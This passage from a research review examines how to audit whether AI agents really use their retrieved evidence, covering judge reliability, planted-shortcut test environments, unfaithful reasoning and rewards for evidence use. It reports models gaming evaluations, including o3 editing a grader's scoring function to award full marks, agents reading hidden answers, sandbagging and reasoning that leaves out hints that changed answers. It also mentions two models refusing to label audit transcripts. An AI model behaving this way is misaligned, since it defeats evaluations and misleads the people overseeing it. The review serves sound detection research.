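The most accurate version used only the information-to-thought reward. These are its averages over seven question-answering benchmarks, along with those of a version that received the same reward from the start:

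| Training | Exact-match accuracy | Information to thought |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, without the extra reward | 43.1% | 0.608 |
| Extra reward introduced gradually | 44.7% | 0.697 |
| Extra reward from the start | 43.3% | 0.766 |

The gain in accuracy is small but probably real. Three repeated training runs averaged 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%, all above the single Search-R1 baseline.

The gain in context use is less certain, because the small judge both supplied the reward and scored the result. An agent could learn to write sentences that this judge scores highly without relying more on its documents. The human labels can't rule this out, because they cover Search-R1's trajectories, not the retrained agent's. Deleting or replacing the retrieved evidence would be a more independent test.

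The results on individual benchmarks also make it less clear that better use of evidence made the agent more accurate. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy rose from 38.1% to 42.3%, while the information-to-thought score rose only from 0.349 to 0.354. On NQ, the score rose from 0.762 to 0.933, but accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point.

Zhou and colleagues describe the version rewarded from the start as hacking the judge, because it scored highest for using information but was less accurate than the gradual version. They may be right, although its accuracy was no lower than Search-R1's. They also suggest that the early reward made the agent explore fewer strategies, which could explain the result without any hacking. Checking whether the agent's references to its documents had become empty would require reading the trajectories.

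### Judges that look for shortcuts

Tests on reward hacking are a useful comparison because the judge has to decide whether a score came from the intended work. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran a test by the evaluation organisation METR, using agent transcripts that people had labelled for misbehaviour. With a threshold that flagged 5% of innocent runs, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the *sandbagging*, in which an agent hides what it can do.

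In one case that every judge caught, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system to solve a programming problem. It found that its code shared a library with the grader, edited the scoring function to give every submission full marks, and explained in its reasoning that the official scorer would now accept anything. This is much easier to recognise than an agent recalling a notice period from memory without saying so.

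When a behaviour is rare, a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 200 of 10,000 runs contain a shortcut, similar to the 2% rate Zhang found for overstated success. A judge that catches all 200 and flags 5% of the other 9,800 will raise 490 false alarms, so 71% of its flags will be wrong. Hall and Thompson conclude that judges are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but not yet good enough when an auditor needs to catch nearly every case.

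They also wanted to test two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. Refusals are a problem for any audit because a judge that refuses mainly on suspicious transcripts leaves out the cases that matter most.

When METR used agents to investigate about 1,300 transcripts from a hacking incident, one of its analysis models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In an audit of context use, such a judge might accept a claim that begins "according to the lease" without checking whether the agent had opened the lease.

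#### A judge that was usually wrong

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *BenchShield*. They gave a model the task description, the agent's trajectory and its score, and asked whether the agent had hacked the reward. Across three trials, the model was right only 36.4% of the time. By majority vote, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the runs without hacks.

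The paper describes the sample as 40 reward-hacking and non-reward-hacking trajectories. The error rates are consistent with 40 of each kind (26 missed hacks and 25 false alarms) but not with 20 of each, because 62.5% of 20 isn't a whole number.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that trajectories alone don't contain enough information for reliable detection. But missing information should push a judge's accuracy towards 50% on a balanced sample, and this judge scored 36%. It probably made systematic errors, for example by using a different definition of hacking from the one behind the labels. Zheng and colleagues note that benchmarks disagree about whether failed attempts, minor rule-breaking and honest solutions that follow an abandoned exploit count as hacking. If the labels counted failed attempts but not abandoned exploits, a judge that did the opposite could easily be wrong more often than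 right.

The labels also relied on evidence that the judge didn't have. Three people reviewed each trajectory, and their final labels drew partly on the grader's code and records of how the score came about. Someone labelling context use could create the same problem by reading the whole lease while the judge sees only the part that fits in its prompt.

BenchShield collects such evidence while the agent runs. It records which files and websites the agent reaches, what it submits to the grader and where the score comes from. Programs check these records against rules, and LLM judges examine selected parts. In one task, agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent worked this out from the billing records, while another downloaded the hidden answers from a public website and converted them to the required format. Both received full marks, but a record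 of the download gives a judge specific evidence to check.

With this evidence, BenchShield reached a verdict in 126 of 144 runs and was right in 121, which is 96% of its verdicts and 84% of all runs. These runs were different from those in the trajectory-only test, and 34 of them only executed the benchmark's own reference solution. The improvement from 36% to 96% therefore exaggerates the value of the extra evidence, although BenchShield never gave a clean verdict to a run that attempted an exploit.

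### Changing what the judge sees

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested the effect of extra evidence more directly by showing judges different views of the same runs. The agent had to match orders with delivery records. Its visible score was the share of orders in its list that it had marked complete. The agent could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without the right evidence. It could also get a misleadingly high score without cheating if it recorded wrong quantities and believed the work was done.

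A program produced the labels by replaying every action and looking for the two ways of cheating. To see whether cheating had raised the score, it repaired the final state, for example by putting the removed orders back, and recalculated it. This is an intervention, like changing the clause in a lease, so the labels don't depend on someone's interpretation of the agent's reasoning.

The most limited view contained the task and the agent's final report. The next added the complete log of actions and results. The fullest also added a list of changes that a program had extracted from the log, such as which required orders the agent had removed. The main test covered 60 runs by a small Llama agent, including 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures:

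| Judge | Definition of cheating in the prompt | Evidence | Cheating caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two named actions | Full log | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two named actions | Log and extracted changes | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two named actions | Full log | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two named actions | Log and extracted changes | 6 | 1 |
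| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Anything that raises the score without real progress | Full log | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Anything that raises the score without real progress | Log and extracted changes | 9 | 1 |

The extracted changes nearly revealed the answer, yet they didn't clearly help either judge. They led Llama to flag twice as many honest failures and Gemini to miss more cheating. Gemini was better at separating cheating from honest failure, but with only 14 attempts to cheat, its exact accuracy is uncertain. A program with two rules caught all 14 and flagged one honest failure.

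Auditors of context use should test whether extra evidence helps before assuming it does. If a program can check part of this, such as whether the agent opened the lease, there is little reason to use a language model for that part.

#### Right labels with false explanations

Kezendirane also tested a form of cheating that no prompt or rule mentioned. For example, an agent that has finished one of four required orders (25%) can add two irrelevant orders to the list and complete them, which raises its score to three out of six (50%).

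Gemini flagged none of 25 scripted runs that used this trick, under any prompt or view. It usually described the extra orders correctly but didn't label them as cheating, even when the prompt defined cheating as any action that raised the score without real progress.

With the full log, Llama flagged all 25 cheating runs and none of the 25 honest runs with similarly incomplete work. However, all 25 of its explanations falsely described the agent as removing required orders, when it had added irrelevant ones. Llama seems to have reacted to any change in the list. With the extracted changes added to its input, it again flagged all 25 cheating runs, but also 15 of the 25 honest ones.

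An auditor who compared only the labels would have trusted Llama's judgement in the first test, but checking a sample of the explanations would have exposed the problem. In an audit of context use, this means checking that the passage the judge quotes exists, contains the answer and appeared before the agent answered.

These results come from one artificial task, small agents and a version of Gemini that reasoned very little before answering. The transcripts were also short. Kezendirane cites Martin and Roger, who found that leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when those actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Judges may therefore do worse on the long trajectories that people most want them to read.

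### Recording planted shortcuts

An evaluator can avoid the need for a judge by planting a shortcut and having software record whether the agent takes it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with 21 text games. They gave agents a simulated file system and hid opportunities to cheat in it, such as a file containing the secret word in Wordle. Every action passes through their software, which applies a fixed rule:

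*h*(observation, action) = 1 if the action triggers the planted hack, and 0 otherwise

The rule for the secret word returns 1 when the agent reads the file. Other planted hacks include bugs in a game's code and files that reveal or change an opponent's instructions. The same action in the same situation always gets the same label, and no model has to interpret the agent's reasoning.

Across 12 models, agents read a hidden solution in 12.7% of trajectories on average, each containing three games. The rate was 0% for GPT-5.4 and 56.3% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In separate experiments, telling models not to cheat reduced the rate but didn't eliminate it, and most models cheated more as the games became harder. An audit that uses only easy tasks could therefore underestimate how often an agent takes shortcuts.

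To adapt this method to leases, an evaluator could put an answer file among the letting company's documents and record whether the agent opens it. This would miss an agent that recalls the usual notice period, because recall doesn't require opening a file. It would also miss shortcuts that the evaluator didn't plant, such as a help page that happens to give the right number.

Opening the file doesn't prove that the agent used it either. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. They argue that many of the hacks were deliberate, since some agents wrote about cheating before doing it, and agents that cheated once usually did so again. For the lease, a better check is to put a wrong number, such as 47 days, in the answer file. An agent that answers 47 days has used the file, by the same logic as Search-G1's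 replacement test.

Planting shortcuts takes some work, because each bug has to suit its game and the original environment must be free of other bugs that would let an agent cheat unrecorded. But once the software is running, it also produces labelled trajectories for testing LLM judges. An evaluator can hide the software's record from a judge and measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity without human labels.

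A test with planted shortcuts covers only the kinds that the evaluator thought to plant. In Kezendirane's scripted runs, Gemini caught all 10 examples of the two known ways of cheating and flagged none of the 10 honest runs, but it missed every example of the unfamiliar one.

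## Whether written reasoning shows what the model used

People and LLM judges who label trajectories rely heavily on what the model writes between receiving a document and answering. This works only if the writing reflects what produced the answer. In experiments, models have described evidence they never received and failed to mention evidence that changed their answers.

### Describing images that nobody sent

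Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models about images without sending any. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, including one about the number on a licence plate. The model should say that there is no image. But GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a commonly used instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to 90–100%.

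The models gave detailed descriptions without images. Gemini-3-Pro read a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The researchers saw no noticeable differences between these descriptions and ones written with an image present. This is their impression, as they don't describe a blinded test in which readers tried to tell the two apart.

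Models often answered correctly without the images or video frames too. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro with and without this visual input on three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three medical or biological ones (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). Without it, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and between 60% and 99% on individual benchmarks.

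For three of the models, the paper gives enough detail to compare the scores directly:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1, with / without images | Gemini-2.5-Pro, with / without | Gemini-3-Pro, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 61.5% / 43.8% | 63.5% / 44.9% | 68.8% / 32.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% / 43.9% | 65.9% / 49.2% | 77.8% / 37.9% |
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% / 47.9% | 68.0% / 49.6% | 81.0% / 44.6% |

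The bounds for closed-book tests imply that at least 25% to 53% of the correct answers needed the images, depending on the model and benchmark. The models therefore do use images, as Asadi and colleagues accept. Some of the accuracy that remains without images is luck. VQA-RAD's questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that scores 80% with images could keep 62.5% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

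The paper also reports that every model kept more than half of its accuracy on every benchmark, but in the table above, Gemini-3-Pro kept 47% on MicroVQA and 49% on MedXpertQA-MM. Different prompts may explain this discrepancy, because naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's score without images on both benchmarks.

To build a fairer test, the researchers removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which was 77% of MicroVQA. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the remaining questions was only 15.4%. Both numbers exaggerate the problem. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so the procedure discards many questions that require the image. It also keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, which are likely to be harder than average for it.

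#### Telling the model that the image is missing

In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks in the table than when they didn't mention the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

Asking for a best guess in a closed-book test, as advised earlier, should help if the model would otherwise refuse to answer. But here it lowered the score, which would make the images seem more necessary than they were. An evaluator should run the test with and without that instruction and use the higher score.

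The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model that can't process images. It learned from 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions it beat the leading image-reading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a model can describe an image convincingly without access to it.

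### Leaving out a hint that changed the answer

Other experiments test for the opposite failure, in which the model uses something that its reasoning doesn't mention. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the answer changes, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

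According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a version of this test in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning doesn't indicate that a model has disclosed what influenced it. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

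Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, the newest from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included a user's suggested answer, a visual pattern, and information about how the question would be graded. They changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The share of these runs in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

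This difference between models affects how much an auditor can infer from a trajectory that mentions no hint. Suppose half of a model's runs rely on a hint, and it never mentions a hint that it didn't use. If it acknowledges 39.7% of the hints it does use, 38% of the runs that mention no hint still relied on one, compared with only 9% if it acknowledges 89.9%. An auditor therefore needs to measure a model's disclosure rate before treating the absence of a mention as evidence that the model didn't use the hint.

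The rates also depend on which classifier labels the cases. In earlier work, Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which a user suggests the answer, agreement between classifiers was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that models recognise a hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and often omit the model's reasoning. Either way, an auditor who reads only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

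Models may not mention information that simply helped them. In one of the studies that Young reviews, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on 445 logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This gives some reason to doubt that models will acknowledge reading a lease more readily than using a leaked answer, even though the user asked them to read the lease.

### Evidence from inside the model

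Researchers with access to a model's internal activations or output probabilities can look for signs of context use without relying on the model's own account. *Mirage* raised the possibility that models also ignore images they do receive. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) tried to detect this from the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct.

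To get examples of each kind of behaviour, they first ran every question with and without its image. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if both runs gave the same answer in very similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model without the image objected that it couldn't see one. They also rephrased each question four times and looked for pairs of responses about the same image with different labels, so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising the topic.

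A simple classifier given one response at a time was right 72.2% of the time for Ovis and 61.2% for Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier based on the difference between the two responses in a pair was right 91.8% and 77.4% of the time. But an auditor normally has only one response, so the lower figures better indicate how useful this would be in an audit.

The labels also have the same weakness as the closed-book test, because a model that gives the same answer with and without the image may still have used the image when it was available. Ben-Levi and colleagues partly recognise this by calling the labels a behavioural proxy. They suggest that some mirages come from clues in the text and others from an internal representation of a false image, but they leave causal tests of this idea to future work.

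Activations can also help show whether a model relied on a hint. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) found that this was easier to detect with greater access to the model's internals. Detection also worked on unfamiliar data in mathematics but not in question answering, which is closer to most audits of context use.

#### Confidence that comes too early

A model that works out its answer should become more confident as it reasons, while one that already has an answer may be confident from the start. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) by stopping the model after each reasoning step and measuring how strongly its probabilities favoured a particular answer.

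The researchers created shortcuts in three ways. Some prompts stated that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain value. The researchers also trained the model on mathematics problems whose question numbers matched their answers, or with a faulty checker that accepted any multiple of five. A run counted as a shortcut if its answer passed only when the hint or fault was present. Confidence tended to rise earlier in these runs.

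GPT-4o tried to identify the shortcuts by reading Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning on mathematics problems, and its F1 scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.64. F1 combines the share of shortcuts that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The confidence method scored 0.73 to 0.91. The two methods scored nearly the same on programming problems with the professor's hint, with 0.633 for the confidence method and 0.627 for GPT-4o.

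These were small models without documents to retrieve. When a document states the answer, early confidence can be legitimate, and a model that has just read "the tenant must give 60 days' notice" should be confident at once. A better test for a lease would compare the model's confidence just before and just after it reads the clause. If the probability of "60 days" jumps from 5% to 95%, the clause very probably supplied the answer, but if it was already 95%, the model didn't need the clause.

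#### How a model decides to cite

Citations are another part of the model's account. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces them. They asked the model simple factual questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other (*activation patching*) and measured whether this made the model more likely to begin a citation.

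The decision to cite depended on many components spread through the model. In an important early step, the model matched a name in the question, such as "Uganda", with the same name in the document. The activity at the point where the model produced its answer was not among the strongest influences, although we would expect it to be if the citation depended on how the model found the answer.

The researchers could also change the citations without changing the answers much. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with a negligible effect on answer accuracy. Weakening a stricter selection of components removed nine of 13 unwarranted citations and made the answers slightly less accurate.

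van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering. The evidence is good for this model and these simple questions, but patching identifies the components involved without tracing how they connect. Name matching might also explain why Khan and Bhuyan could move a citation by planting four words in another passage, though they tested different models.

### Two results for Search-R1 that seem to conflict

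Two ways of measuring Search-R1's use of retrieved documents gave very different results. When Claude judged Search-R1's reasoning, the information-to-thought score was 68.5% on NQ and 56.4% on HotpotQA. But when Cheng and colleagues replaced the key fact in the retrieved documents, about 95% of Search-R1's correct answers changed. If the scores mean that the agent ignores its documents about a third of the time or more, it is odd that changing the key fact nearly always changes a correct answer.

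The two studies measured different things:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they tested | Whether the reasoning considers the retrieved text | Whether the answer changes when the key fact does |
| What they counted | Each retrieved text with the reasoning that follows it | Each correct answer that followed a search |
| Agent | The published 7-billion-parameter version | Their own 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions, trained with a bonus for answering correctly without searching |
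| Questions | NQ and HotpotQA | NQ and 2WikiMultiHopQA |
| Result | 56–69% | 94–95% |

The difference in what they counted could by itself produce most of the gap. Suppose an agent searches three times for each question. The first two searches find nothing useful, and the agent moves on without comment. The third finds the answer, which the agent writes down and submits. A judge would find that the agent considers the retrieved text in only a third of its reasoning, yet replacing the fact in the third result could change every answer.

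Cheng and colleagues also counted only correct answers, which leaves out many runs in which the agent misread or overlooked the evidence. The judge's score covers both correct and incorrect answers. For the reasons given earlier, the 95% may be too high.

The two measures could disagree even on identical runs, because a model can use evidence without writing about it. This probably happened in the run about Louisa Goldman's husband. The agent wrote that it had found nothing about him, but its final answer was "partner", and the retrieved article describes Goldman's son as a partner at Goldman Sachs. Replacing "partner" with "chairman" in the article would test whether the agent took the word from there.

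The models in *Mirage* wrote about evidence that couldn't have affected their answers. An agent might likewise write "the lease gives 30 days" after recalling the usual term rather than using the lease. A judge would count that as context use, even though the answer would stay the same in a replacement test.

Running both tests on the same trajectories would show how often each kind of mismatch occurs. Until someone does this, neither score can be used to correct the other. The judge's score measures how often the agent writes about what it retrieved, and the replacement result is better evidence of whether the agent's correct answers depended on the retrieved material.

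### Records and testimony

Trajectories are still useful, because they contain more than the model's reasoning. The software that runs the agent also logs each tool call and what the tool returned. These entries record what happened, whereas the reasoning is more like the model's own account of what it did. If a model writes that it checked a lease but never opened it, the log will contain no tool call that returned the lease.

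The simplest way to expose a mirage is to check a record of what the model received. Asadi and colleagues warn that an image could fail to upload, or get lost inside a larger system, and that a model might then produce a confident diagnosis anyway. Someone who read only the reasoning would see a plausible radiology report, but checking the record would reveal that the model received no X-ray.

Records can also rule out context use without anyone reading the reasoning. On 600 NQ questions, Cheng and colleagues found that their version of Search-R1 answered 9% correctly without searching and another 28% correctly after a search. About 24% of its correct answers can't have come from retrieved documents. The replacement test leaves these runs out. Even if 95% of the correct answers after a search depended on the documents, those answers would make up about 72% of all the correct answers. This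 version's bonus for answering without a search may have made correct answers without a search more common than in the original.

If neither the lease nor any text derived from it was in the context, the answer can't have depended on the lease. To establish this, the auditor needs a complete log and has to check every route by which the lease's contents could have reached the model. An agent that never opened the lease may still have seen the notice clause in a search preview, an earlier message or another agent's summary.

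Opening a document doesn't establish that the model used it. The order of events can help. If the model writes "60 days" before it receives the lease, that number can't have first come from the lease. But the lease could still have affected the final answer, since the model might have changed its answer if the lease had said 90.

Written reasoning is more useful as evidence when the auditor can compare it with the material the model was given. If the reasoning includes a detail that appears only in the lease, such as the landlord's 90 days, that is good evidence that the model used the lease, whether or not its explanation is honest. The same check works for images. The model made up the plate number "BYR 3342", as there was no photograph. If a photograph had shown that plate, the model would almost certainly have read it, because it would be very unlikely to guess all three letters and four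 digits.

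## What happens when context use is itself rewarded

Developers can add a check for context use to the reward, so that a model scores higher when it draws on its documents. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, gives a reason to try this by conjecturing that outcome rewards teach models to guess and then verify. It proposes penalising that process during training. Several such rewards have made models more accurate, but developers still need to audit the results, because each reward measures something slightly different from context use and a model can learn to exploit the difference.

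### Paying for the right passages

Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, found that a model trained on long documents with an outcome reward soon stopped getting better at finding the relevant passages. To explain this, they split the task into choosing evidence and answering from it:

P(*Z*, *y* | *X*, *Q*) = P(*Z* | *X*, *Q*) × P(*y* | *X*, *Q*, *Z*)

Here *X* is the document, *Q* is the question, *Z* is the set of passages the model chooses, and *y* is its answer. The model shows which passages it chose by listing their numbers before it answers.

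One of their training questions comes from *The Last American*, a novel about a vanished people called the Mehrikans. It asks why they died out despite defeating a European fleet, and the reference list contains four passages. Suppose a model selects each of the four independently with probability 0.1, and earns a reward of 1 only when it selects them all. The *gradient* for one passage is how fast the average reward rises as training makes the model more inclined to select it:

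0.1 × (1 − 0.1) × 0.1³ = 0.09 × 0.001 = 0.00009

The factor of 0.001 is the chance that the model has already selected the other three passages. In the other 999 of every 1,000 attempts, adding the fourth earns no reward, so the model gets almost no signal that it was a good choice.

Suppose the model also earns 1 for each needed passage it selects, whatever else it selects. This adds 0.09 to the gradient, a thousand times as much as the outcome reward does. The difference shrinks as the model improves. At a selection probability of 0.9, the outcome reward alone gives a gradient of about 0.066.

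Chen and colleagues prove a general version, in which the outcome gradient is at most the product of *p*(1 − *p*) (0.09 here), the passage's largest possible contribution, and the chance that the other selected evidence makes it useful. They state that this limit holds even for models whose choices are correlated, but it can fail for those models. If a model selected all four passages together in a tenth of its attempts and none of them otherwise, the gradient would be 0.09, ten times the stated limit of 0.009. Models probably do tend to select related passages together, so they may learn more from outcome rewards than the calculation suggests. The Mehrikan question is also easier than the calculation assumes, because one of its four passages mentions the climate, the nervous diseases and the fall in population.

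*CoEM* (2026) applies a similar analysis to facts that a model saves to memory as it reads. Checking each fact against its source can give useful feedback even when a different, missing fact makes the final answer wrong.

#### A reward that discourages listing everything

A bonus for every needed passage would teach the model to list the whole document. Chen and colleagues therefore score the list by its *precision* (the share of listed passages that were needed) and its *recall* (the share of needed passages that it lists), with more weight on recall:

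*F* = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Their training documents have 64 passages each. If four are needed and the model lists all 64, recall is 1 but precision is only 0.0625, so *F* is 0.25. The full reward is

reward = *A* + 0.1*F* + 0.9*AF*

where *A* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Most of the bonus therefore depends on getting the answer right:

| Passages listed | Answer | Reward |
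|---|---|---|
| Exactly the four needed | Correct | 2.00 |
| All 64 | Correct | 1.25 |
| None of the four | Correct | 1.00 |
| Exactly the four needed | Wrong | 0.10 |

They trained three models on 46,000 questions about books, research papers and code. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the questions and decided which passages each one needed, so the reward measures agreement with that model's choices. These are the accuracy scores for the largest of the three, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

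| Benchmark | Before training | Outcome reward only | LongRLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER-QA | 75.20 | 73.17 | 88.90 |
| LongBench v2 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 46.5 |
| LongReason | 73.55 | 72.33 | 78.42 |

The paper's headline gain on RULER-QA, from 73.17 to 88.90, is measured against the outcome-only model. Outcome-only training had slightly lowered the original model's score, so LongRLVR's gain over the original is 13.7 points, not 15.7. For the other two benchmarks, the paper's introduction reports gains over the original model, from 40.2 to 46.5 and from 73.55 to 78.42. The two smaller models improved by similar amounts, and on RULER-QA, LongRLVR beat outcome-only training by about 12 points for both.

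These gains are large. Because the benchmarks score answers rather than passage lists, the models learned more than how to write good lists. The answer reward still mattered. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model only for its lists, its LongBench v2 score rose quickly and then fell.

But higher accuracy doesn't show that the answers depend on the listed passages. The model can still use the rest of the document or its memory when it answers, and the reward doesn't test whether changing a listed passage changes the answer.

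### Proof-of-Use

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did include such a change in its reward, to try to prevent *tool-call hacking*. This is when an agent earns high rewards by making well-formed tool calls and giving correct answers, although its reasoning and actions don't depend causally on what the tools return.

They describe two signs of it. The first, which follows directly from the definition, is that a meaningful change to the returned text changes neither the reasoning nor the answer. The second is that the agent relies on a single tool. When they trained an existing type of agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools, web searches made up 94.6% of its calls and visits to web pages only 3.2%. The second sign is much weaker evidence, because an agent that only searches the web could still depend entirely on the results.

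In a more convincing case, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's response with the word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information it needed and moved on to its next check, while the agent trained with Proof-of-Use wrote that it had found nothing relevant and would try another tool. The researchers report seeing this contrast consistently, but they show only one step and give no count.

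#### Citations, altered evidence and supported answers

The method gives every retrieved item an identifier. After each tool call, the agent must begin its reasoning by stating whether the results were helpful. If it writes "yes", it must cite at least one identifier, and if it writes "no", it must cite none. Training combines three rewards.

The *citation reward* is +1 for a step that follows these rules and cites only identifiers that exist, and −1 for any other step. Because the reward depends only on form, an agent could earn the full reward by citing an arbitrary result every time or by declaring every result unhelpful.

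To compute the *evidence-sensitive reward*, the researchers change the evidence at one randomly chosen step. If the agent wrote "yes" at that step, they replace the cited text with off-topic text and reward the agent according to how far the probability of "yes" falls, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. If the agent wrote "no", they replace one result with an invented passage that looks relevant, and a larger rise in the probability of "yes" earns a larger reward.

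This does test whether the agent's verdict depends on the context, but not whether its answer does. An agent could learn to recognise relevant passages, mark them "helpful", and then answer from memory. In the lease example, such an agent would correctly change its verdict if someone replaced the notice clause with a recipe, but it might still answer "30 days" if someone changed the clause to 45 days.

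The third reward scores the answer. Early in training it mostly measures whether the cited evidence supports the answer, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. As the agent's answers improve, the weight shifts to whether they are correct. The total is the average of the three rewards, or −1 if the output has the wrong format. Late in training, a correct answer with perfect citations but no sensitivity to the evidence would receive (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Sensitivity of 0.7 would raise that to 0.90.

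#### What the results measure

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two question-answering datasets and tested it on seven. The fairest comparison is with the DeepResearcher agent that they trained with the same tools. When a language model judged the answers, Proof-of-Use was more accurate on all seven datasets, by 4.2 to 10.6 percentage points. Its lead in F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer, was smaller on every dataset, from 0.6 to 7.6 points. Training had also rewarded answers that a language model judged correct, which may partly explain the difference between the two measures.

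Adding a useless tool also hurt Proof-of-Use less than the original DeepResearcher. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it lowered Proof-of-Use's score from 45.6 to 43.9 and DeepResearcher's from 38.9 to 31.8.

Before reinforcement learning, the Proof-of-Use agent learned from example trajectories written by GPT-5. With that training alone, it scored 45.5 on HotpotQA, compared with 67.2 for the finished agent. The comparison lacks an agent that started from the same examples and was then rewarded only for correct answers, so it can't separate the effect of the new rewards from the effect of starting with GPT-5's examples.

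More importantly, none of these scores measures tool-call hacking as the paper defines it. The obvious measure would be a replacement test on the final answer, and accuracy, tool counts and one printed example are a poor substitute for it.

### Masking the evidence after each search

CIPO applies a test of dependence to the agent's reasoning as well. After each search, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, take the reasoning and search query that the agent wrote next. They calculate how probable the model finds those exact words when it can see the search results, and again when they block its attention to them:

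score = (log-probability with evidence visible − log-probability with it masked) / number of tokens

Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the results visible and −1.5 with them masked. The score is then 1, so seeing the results made each token about 2.7 times as likely on average. After a search that returned the relevant clause, a sentence like "clause 14 gives the tenant 60 days" would score highly because the model would be unlikely to write it without seeing the clause, while "I should now give the answer" would score close to zero.

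The test doesn't require running the agent again, so it added only 4.6% to the time for each training step with a 7-billion-parameter model and 9.2% with a 3-billion-parameter one. It masks only the latest results and scores the reasoning and query that follow. A separate outcome reward scores the final answer.

With the 7-billion-parameter model, the two rewards worked much better together than apart:

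| Reward | Runs using supportive evidence | Runs using irrelevant evidence | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.372 |
| Masking score only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 0.430 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 0.504 |

The second row shows a weakness of rewarding dependence. The model responded more to what it retrieved, including material irrelevant to the answer. The first row probably understates what outcome rewards can achieve, because ordinary GRPO training of the same model reached 0.429 in another comparison in the same paper.

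As a control, Guo and colleagues also masked a random stretch of context of the same size instead of the search results. With the 3-billion-parameter model, this gave an average F1 of 0.382, against 0.456 for the full method. The benefit therefore seems to come from masking the search results specifically, rather than from masking in general.

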